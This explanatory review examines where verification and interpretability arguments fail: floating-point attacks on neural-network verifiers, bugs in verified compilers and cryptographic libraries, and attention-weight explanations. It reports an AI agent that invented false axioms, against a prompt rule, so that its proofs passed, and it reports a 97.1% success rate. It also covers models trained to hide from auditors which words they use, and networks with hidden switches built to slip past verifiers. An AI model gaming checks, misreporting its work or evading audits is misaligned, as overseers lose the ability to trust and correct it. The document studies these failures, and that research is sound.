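Certified radii can also be a poor guide to choosing a system's settings. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not see inside the model. They found that the settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that defeated the attacks while preserving accuracy.

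### Proofs in real numbers, programs with rounding

The theorems behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but most computers run neural networks with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. The network that runs therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof, which is an implementation gap.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this small difference to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that would be both sound and complete in exact arithmetic. They first darkened a natural image until MIPVerify would only just certify it. Next, they used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the model closest to a different answer. They then made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of the resulting image until rounding errors made the model give a different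 answer. This gave them an adversarial example that MIPVerify had declared impossible. They repeated the attack on several of the methods that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, offers for running the same network. Each method rounds differently, so each needed its own adversarial images.

Rounding errors can also undermine certificates for images that nobody has darkened first. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered images and unmodified models. For a linear classifier, which gives one label when w·x + b is positive and another when it is negative, the exact certified radius is

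R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If the computer rounds the certified radius R up, the certificate covers a thin layer of points on the wrong side of the boundary. Jin and colleagues moved the image straight towards the boundary, stopped at the certified radius, and tried many neighbouring floating-point numbers. They found adversarial examples inside the certified radius, where a valid certificate guarantees there are none, in more than half the cases with random linear classifiers, up to 23% with a linear classifier trained on MNIST, and up to 15% with a neural network. When they also ruled out rounding errors in measuring the change to the image, the rates fell but stayed above zero.

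These attacks refute the guarantee but may be of little practical use to an attacker. Some of the adversarial examples are inside the radius by a difference that shows only in the thirteenth decimal place. An attacker who can make a change of that size can probably make a slightly larger one, which the certificate doesn't cover. Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from each radius does not restore the guarantee in general, because the error depends on the data and on the number of operations in the model. They could still attack some certificates after subtracting 0.1.

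Someone who designs the network can make the error far larger. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that takes a single number x, sets a = 210/255 (about 0.82), and answers 1 if (x − a) + a = x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds, so the answer is always 1 and a certificate of any size is correct. On a computer, the subtraction can round off the last digits of x, and adding a back does not restore them. When the computer adds noise to a, the result almost always passes the test, but when it adds noise to 0, the result passes only 46% of the time. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 therefore certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, even though the smoothed classifier answers 0 at x = 0, which is 0.82 away.

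Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images. They proved that, in a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a classifier could receive certificates of radius 3 for all of the first 1,000 test images and still have an adversarial example within a distance of 1 of each. They compare the risk to the diesel scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. A dishonest company could similarly rig a classifier for a test set it had seen. But for the ordinary image classifiers they tested, correcting for rounding hardly changed the certificates.

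### When the order of a sum matters

In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0. The format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³ before subtracting. Reordering the calculation as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this example to show why proofs about the real-valued network may not hold for the deployed one. A neural network mostly computes long sums, and rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which the terms are added. That order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once, and on parallel hardware it can vary between runs. A verifier may correctly bound the exact answer, fully accounting for its own rounding errors, and still miss answers that the deployed program can produce. Running the verifier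 in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

To demonstrate this, Szász and colleagues used sums of this kind as hidden switches in an MNIST classifier. The classifier was 98.11% accurate with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. With the same weights and images, one version, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

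Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration caught the easiest switch based on the order of addition, and four caught a harder one. None caught the hardest, or a switch that turned on when the deployed network used a different number format from the verifier. The hardest switch never turned on in the eight environments they tried, so one could argue that missing it had not yet misled anyone. They reply that users can rarely list every order of addition their system might use, so a verifier should cover them all. That objection is weaker for the switch based on number format, which did turn on in a standard format and made the network get almost every image wrong.

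These switches require the attacker to supply the network. That could happen if a company gets a model from an outsider and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it.

### Verifiers with bugs

A verifier is also software, so even if its design is sound, its code may not implement that design correctly. Such errors are hard to notice because the verifier's most impressive results are on problems that no other tool can solve, so there is no other tool's answer to compare them with.

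At the 2023 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual contest between verifiers, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every problem in a set that used vision transformers, a type of image model. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The competition had no answer key and relied on one tool's counterexample to expose another tool's false proof, but no participant had found a counterexample to any of these problems.

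Zhou and colleagues therefore built a test with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points by a narrow margin, and used adversarial training to make the networks robust almost everywhere else. They discarded any planted point that strong attacks could find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 planted counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness for any of them must be wrong.

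The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers. In one of its two modes, α,β-CROWN reported false proofs for ten planted counterexamples in two networks that used average pooling, a step that replaces small patches of values with their averages. NeuralSAT did the same. Both tools used a software library written for patches that neither overlap nor leave gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without warning for other patches. Because the two verifiers shared this code, their agreement was not independent evidence that the results were correct. The library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs across three networks. Its developers suspected the interaction with an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

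Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs on most of the networks, and none from a fourth verifier, PyRAT, on any of them. The test shows that the three tools had bugs, but it is weak evidence of how often they err in ordinary use, because Zhou and colleagues designed the networks to provoke mistakes. The networks were also small and artificial, with at most 75 input numbers.

The 2025 competition included 50 problems of this type, all of which had counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeuralSAT claimed proofs for 12 of them and another verifier, CORA, for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had proposed the problems.

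The organizers also ran into the rounding problem when some counterexamples broke the required property on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier competitions. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance for rounding and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the main track, including cases where a tool failed to supply a counterexample.

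| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound, so its errors are not evidence against proof-based tools. The scoring rule is more worrying, because with no tolerance the 30 false proofs on the planted problems counted as correct and earned points. On a set of CIFAR-100 problems, NNV came first without the tolerance and last with it, because the tolerance turned 19 of its 190 accepted proofs into errors. α,β-CROWN reported 1,493 proofs in the main track, and neither rule exposed an error in any of them.

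### Repairs and their costs

Interval arithmetic can account for many rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value always lies between them. Jin and colleagues propose calculating certified radii this way, which makes the radii slightly smaller. But Szász and colleagues prove that this method does not cover every deployed network. It works if the deployed system always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier needs to find the one that gives the most extreme result, and they suspect that finding it is intractable in general. It is safer to keep the hardware, software and batch size fixed, and to verify the network again after any change. Voráček and Hein offer a version of randomized smoothing that is sound in floating-point arithmetic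 and adds almost no running time for images.

Developers can also deploy the network in *fixed-point* arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point. The rounding error then has a known limit, so a verifier can allow for it. However, developers must first convert the network and then verify the converted version. Voráček and Hein note that an existing integer-only version of randomized smoothing does not support some modern designs, such as transformers.

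The main repair for bugs in verifiers is to have the verifier produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check, an approach also used for ordinary software. Users then have to trust only the checker. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues report in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that such proofs tend to be extremely large, which limits their use. Many fast verifiers work on a simplified version of the network, so they need a second proof that the simplification is valid. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) presents the first method for generating that second proof, and describes the work as preliminary. Kaulen and colleagues list compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A checked proof about the real-valued network would still not cover rounding errors in the deployed one.

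None of these repairs would stop the Shadow Attack, because the certificates issued for its images were already correct. A defender would need certificates based on a different measure of distance, under which the altered swan counts as close to the original photograph. Voráček and Hein mention work on measures designed to match human perception. Even with a perfect measure, a certificate would guarantee only that both pictures get the same label, which may be wrong.

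## Do machine-checked proofs of software survive testing?

Neural-network verifiers have only begun to produce proofs that a separate program can check, but some developers of ordinary software have used such proofs for years. They write them in a *proof assistant*, such as Coq (now called Rocq) or Lean, which checks every step of a proof that a program meets its specification.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

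CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written in the C language into instructions for a processor. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), CompCert's developers proved that the compiled code has the same observable behaviour as the original program if two conditions hold. CompCert must finish compiling the program, and the program must never do anything that the C standard leaves undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer.

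The guarantee also depends on a *trusted computing base*, the components that must work correctly but that the proof does not cover. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to work on computer security in 1981. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists CompCert's trusted components as Coq, the tools that turn the proved code into a running program, the formal definition of C, and some unverified steps at the start and end of compilation. The compiled program also needs an operating system and hardware that behave as expected. The line between the proved code and everything else is called the *verification boundary*.

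In terms of the three premises, the structure is a program with a machine-checked proof, running on components that behave as the proof assumes. The property is that the program meets its specification, which ensures safety only if the specification is correct. A machine checks the deduction, so an inference gap is unlikely, and most failures should be implementation gaps or specification gaps.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

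Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program large numbers of randomly generated inputs. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

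Version 1.6 of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, mistranslated the test −1 <= (1 && x). The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the result should be 1, but the compiled code returned 0. An unsigned comparison would give that result, because it treats −1 as 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's front end, which its developers had not verified. They later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

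Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so it cannot be below −32,768. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong translations in the verified middle of the compiler after about six years of processor time. All the other compilers they tested had bugs in that part. Csmith was designed to find errors there, so the result is good evidence for the proof, although its random programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

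John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran two sets of a million random programs through newer versions of CompCert and again found no wrong translations. The comparison compilers, GCC and Clang, made only one error between them, but Regehr had switched off their optimizers, whereas CompCert optimizes its code. He expected GCC and Clang each to mistranslate a few programs in a million with optimization on. Xavier Leroy, CompCert's main developer, replied that Csmith had found several cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error. These cases do not contradict the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds.

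### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several servers that must keep their data consistent even when messages are lost or machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

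Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer value. Verdi erased the previous copy of its state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

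One of the eleven bugs crashed code generated from Verdi's verified source. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that called itself once for each missing entry ran out of memory. The proof did not account for memory use. There was also a specification gap for anyone who needed the system to stay running, because Verdi's developers had proved only that it gives consistent answers.

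Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server to switch off its protection against duplicate requests, and the altered version still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about this and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution.

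The other three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, read the verifier's summary but missed a later message reporting that the underlying prover had crashed. After a crash, it therefore accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found none in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, since the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users. But the protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and all four unverified systems had protocol bugs.

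### 105 million runs of lean-zip

A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the program from April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code would not know it was verified, then asked the agent to find bugs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs.

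The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but found one in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so when n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can then write past the end of that space. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file triggered the error, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

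A second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser used the file size given in the header without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The developers had not proved anything about this parser.

This test is weaker evidence for the proofs than the Csmith results. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's design already makes unlikely, and would have missed many cases where decompression returned the wrong data. The theorem about compressing and decompressing also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would write the file by hand.

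### The dispute over libcrux

The libraries libcrux and hpke-rs provide encryption for other software, including the messaging app Signal. The company Cryspen maintains both and has verified parts of libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The paper refers to Cryspen as "CE Labs".

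One of the nine bugs caused real decryption failures in Signal. Another was in hpke-rs, which used a 32-bit counter to give each message a number. This kind of encryption is secure only if no number is used twice, but the counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and began repeating numbers.

The easiest of the other four to follow is a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, it calculates 3329x / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually do this by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder:

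Decompress(x) = ⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Someone had apparently copied the constant from compression, where 1664 is correct because the divisor is 3329. With d = 1 and x = 1, the correct answer is ⌊3330 / 2⌋ = 1665, but the specification gives ⌊4993 / 2⌋ = 2496. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, a post from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, states that the two formulas disagree on every input at the values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is a slight exaggeration, since both give 0 when d = 11 and x = 0.

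The program itself used the correct formula, so this mistake did not put users at risk. But the proof should have failed, because the program and the specification disagreed. According to Symbolic Software, the developers had marked the proof as *admitted*, which tells the checker to accept a statement without proof. The same post describes a false lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, fit in a single bit. The default settings skipped the check on that file too, although the project's documentation listed it as fully verified.

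Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen a week after Kobeissi's first report and before the post about specifications. He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that the project documents which modules these are, and that users also have to trust the compiler and the verification tools. He acknowledged two recent bugs in unverified parts of libcrux, one of them his own, but wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also reported that in nine years of use of an older library, HACL\*, its developers twice found errors in its specifications, and users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified code around it.

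The wrong constant weakens the claim that the code provably follows the standard, though it does not contradict Bhargavan's statement about the code. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before the developers accept it, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated process that ever switched on the skipped checks.

The critic and the maintainers were in open conflict. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its fixes, accused it of bad faith and later adopted the fixes. Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient. Readers can check the constant, but much of the rest of the account comes from one side. Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. The two projects differed in how they documented the limits of their proofs, ran the proofs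 automatically and told users what the proofs covered.

### Failures at the edge

The table shows where the reported bugs were. For CompCert it leaves out crashes of the compiler.

| Software | Proved program code | Unverified code and runtime | Specifications, models and proofs | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
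| lean-zip | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The bugs in unverified code, runtimes and verification tools are implementation gaps, because part of the deployed system lacked the proof or reliable foundation that the argument assumed. CompCert's faulty PowerPC model is also an implementation gap, because it allowed something the real processor could not do. The false lemma in libcrux is another, because the file lacked the checked proof that its documentation claimed. IronFleet's missing requirement and libcrux's wrong constant are specification gaps.

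Testers deliberately searched the proved parts of CompCert and the distributed systems, so the zeros there do not simply reflect where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues offer an explanation. One programming mistake is enough to make unverified code fail, but proved code fails to meet its requirements only if there is also a mistake in the specification or the verifier that happens to hide the programmer's mistake.

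This suggests concentrating tests on the boundary. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary alone, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. The verification tools need testing as well. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to fifty bugs being fixed in one such tool, Frama-C. Another approach is to stay inside the boundary. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control platform for nuclear plants whose developers compile its code with CompCert and avoid all of the compiler's unproved extensions.

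### When AI writes the proofs

AI has made it much easier to prove more of a program. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's code directly from the machine instructions, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people still have to trust. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes similar proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that these proofs rule out crashes only from chosen starting points, for inputs under 64 MB, and on a model of one type of processor and operating system.

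An AI agent can also produce a proof that passes the checker without proving what it should. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, asked an agent to fill in the missing proofs for a library that Signal uses. The agent reported success on 97.1% of them. An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had made up, ten of which were false for some inputs. The prompt had forbidden new axioms, but no program enforced the rule. An automatic check did stop the agent from changing the specification at any point. Sun and colleagues then added automatic checks for the other rules, and the new version completed the library's proofs in 11.4 hours.

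Such checks can keep a specification fixed, but they cannot show whether it was right. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software written and proved by AI agents, calls a mismatch between the specification and the published standard the largest remaining risk. One such mismatch had let a faulty encoder through. The standard may also be wrong. Reviewers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) found defects in published standards as well as in the specifications based on them.

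## Do attention weights explain a model's prediction?

People who oversee a machine learning model may want to know why it produced a particular output, such as whether a hiring model took an applicant's gender into account. Many language models have a component called *attention*, which gives each input word a numerical weight. Developers can highlight the words with the largest weights and present them as the reason for the output.

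### A weighted average

A typical text classifier first runs the text through an *encoder*, which turns each word i into a vector (a list of numbers) hᵢ. The classifier then scores each vector, and a softmax converts the scores into weights αᵢ that are positive and add up to one. The last layer makes its prediction from the weighted average

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The prediction depends on the text only through c, and a word with a larger weight seems to make up more of c, so many researchers concluded that such a word must have mattered more to the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quotes a typical statement from 2016: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

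Different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Suppose a film review contains "awful" and "dreadful", and the encoder gives both the same vector, so that h₁ = h₂ = h. Their weighted average is then c = α₁h + α₂h = h, whatever the weights are. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 highlight "awful" and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 highlight "dreadful", but the prediction is identical. In general, moving an amount δ of weight from the first word to the second changes c by δ(h₂ − h₁), so the effect depends on the vectors as well as the weights. The length of each vector also matters. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the average, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.

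Each vector also combines information from several words. A BiLSTM, a common encoder, reads the text in both directions and carries information along, so the vector for "the" may contain much of the model's information about "awful" three words later. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, mix information between words in every layer. The weight applies to this mixed vector, but the highlighting appears on a single word. This is an inference gap because the model does compute the weighted average, but a word's importance does not follow from its weight.

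### Different weights, same prediction

How much this matters in practice depends on the vectors that trained models produce. Jain and Wallace tested BiLSTM models on tasks including judging film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about news stories, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and the change in the output when the word is left out. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Across the datasets, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leaving words out. For a simpler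 model whose encoder processes each word separately, agreement with gradients was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84. This fits the suspicion that much of the disagreement arises because the encoder mixes information between words.

"Attention is not Explanation" next changed the weights while keeping the vectors fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, it found weights almost as different as its measure allows. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but both gave a prediction of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

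Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that these predictions depend on a few telltale words, and that nothing else in the text supports them if attention moves away from those words.

### Removing the heaviest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an easier standard by asking only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the last layer, ignoring any earlier mixing. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the largest leaves 0.75 and 0.25.

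The main models gave each review or online question one of five or ten possible labels, using attention over its sentences. Removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the predicted label more often than removing a random one. But in about 84–90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label.

This does not prove that the top sentence was unimportant. If three sentences each make it clear that a question is about sport, removing any one of them leaves the label unchanged. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items, from the largest attention weight down, until the label changed, and compared this with other orders. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. Ranking by gradient usually did better than ranking by attention. In every model with an encoder that mixed information across words, the gradient order needed fewer removals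 on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention weights do indicate importance, but noisily.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

The experiments so far used models that nobody had tried to rig. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a dishonest developer could use attention to mislead an auditor. During training, they added a penalty to the loss:

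R = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention weight on a list of forbidden words, such as "she" and "Mr", and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ if half the weight falls on forbidden words and about 0.01λ if 1% does. It discourages the model from putting attention weight on these words, but not from using them to make its prediction.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data chosen so that gender was a useful clue. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words and was 96.4% accurate. With the penalty, the share fell to 0.08% and the accuracy stayed the same. A model trained without the gender words reached only 93.3%, which suggests that the model trained with the penalty was still using them. The method also worked on BERT, an early transformer with many sets of attention weights called *heads*. Pruthi and colleagues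 could keep the weight on forbidden words close to zero in every head, so an auditor who checked each head would have found no sign that the model used those words.

They then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with the original attention and for none with the rigged attention. The students still gave the rigged highlighting an average score of 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the original. The sample was small, but the students agreed with each other almost perfectly.

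In a second task, the model had to identify a person's gender in biographies that Pruthi and colleagues had labelled using the pronouns alone. After training a rigged BiLSTM, they set its remaining attention weights on the pronouns to zero. It still got over 99% of cases right, because the encoder had copied the pronouns' information into the vectors of neighbouring words. A model that could not mix information between words fell to about 50% in the same test. It had kept its accuracy under the penalty by making the pronouns' vectors longer, so that a tiny attention weight was enough.

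In a test on film reviews, the penalty used to rig attention cut the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%, though BERT's barely fell. The experiments show that a developer can make attention misleading, so an auditor with reason to distrust the developer cannot rely on attention alone. They do not measure how often attention misleads when nobody has tampered with it.

### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

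Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with other importance measures convincing, but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parts trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and chosen new ones separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding another does not make the one offered by attention false.

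Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones to see whether the model needs attention. On a set of news articles, equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights in such a model will obviously make little difference, so they dropped that dataset and a similar one from their later tests. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights helped somewhat there.

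Another test retrains the model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from retraining alone. They varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising. But this variation also makes the weights harder to rely on.

They also trained a complete adversarial model to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This was harder than choosing new weights for each text, but on all four remaining datasets they found adversarial models with clearly different attention and about the same accuracy as the original.

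The last test reuses the attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this model too. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
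| Weights from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, so the original weights are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights did badly on three of the four datasets, and on both sets of film reviews they did worse than equal weights. On the anaemia dataset they did as well as the original weights, but they also differed less from the original weights there.

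This result is good evidence that ordinary attention tends to find words useful for the task. It is weaker evidence that the BiLSTM made its prediction because of those words, since the test measures what a different model can do with them. The adversarial models also show that a BiLSTM can predict well while its attention points to unhelpful words.

### What the tests can settle

Part of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a *faithful* one, which describes how the model links its input to its output. They accept that the alternative weights should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, but argue that this does not invalidate work that only seeks plausible ones. Plausibility is the wrong property for safety, because the rigged highlighting of Pruthi and colleagues was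 plausible to its readers and still hid what an auditor would look for. An argument that rests on plausible explanations therefore also has a specification gap.

The evidence against faithfulness has limits too. Low agreement with gradients counts against attention only if gradients are a good standard. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites later work by Neely and colleagues, who found little agreement among a range of importance measures. Jain and Wallace had anticipated part of this objection. In their experiments, importance scores from gradients and from leaving words out generally agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. They also acknowledged that the attention component might never produce the alternative weights they found, and that a prediction can have several good explanations.

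Most of these experiments also involved classifying a single text, where attention may matter least. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reports a finding by Vashishth and colleagues that equal weights substantially degrade a translation model, whereas random weights hardly affect text classification. The classification results may therefore not carry over to tasks that depend on attention.

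Bastings and Filippova then ask why anyone should use attention for this purpose when *saliency methods* are designed to measure which input words mattered most. Some of these methods use gradients, and others remove words and record the change in the output. They usually follow the whole calculation from the input words to the prediction, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. Convenience is little reason to prefer attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also cite evidence that saliency methods are better than attention at matching words to their translations, even though translation is where researchers first used attention to inspect a model.

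Saliency methods have their own faults. Removing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the word mattered. Word scores also show little about how a model combined the words, which is one reason some researchers design models around human concepts instead. Still, the argument for preferring saliency methods to attention is hard to answer if the goal is faithful word scores. Researchers who defended attention had mostly shown that it contains some information about importance, not that it is the best source.

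### Attention in current language models

A large transformer has hundreds of attention heads or more, spread over many layers. Much of their attention goes to *attention sinks*, which are tokens (words or pieces of words) that carry little information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. If attention weights measured importance, the most important part of almost any text would be a marker for its beginning.

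Much of this comes from the size of each token's *value vector*, which is what the token contributes to the weighted average. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open-weight models, the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than that of other tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that process images, where sinks in the image took 29–77% of the attention within it but supplied only 3–16% of the output's size. In some layers of Gemma-4, however, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and removing them changed the output considerably, so the effect of a large weight can differ between models.

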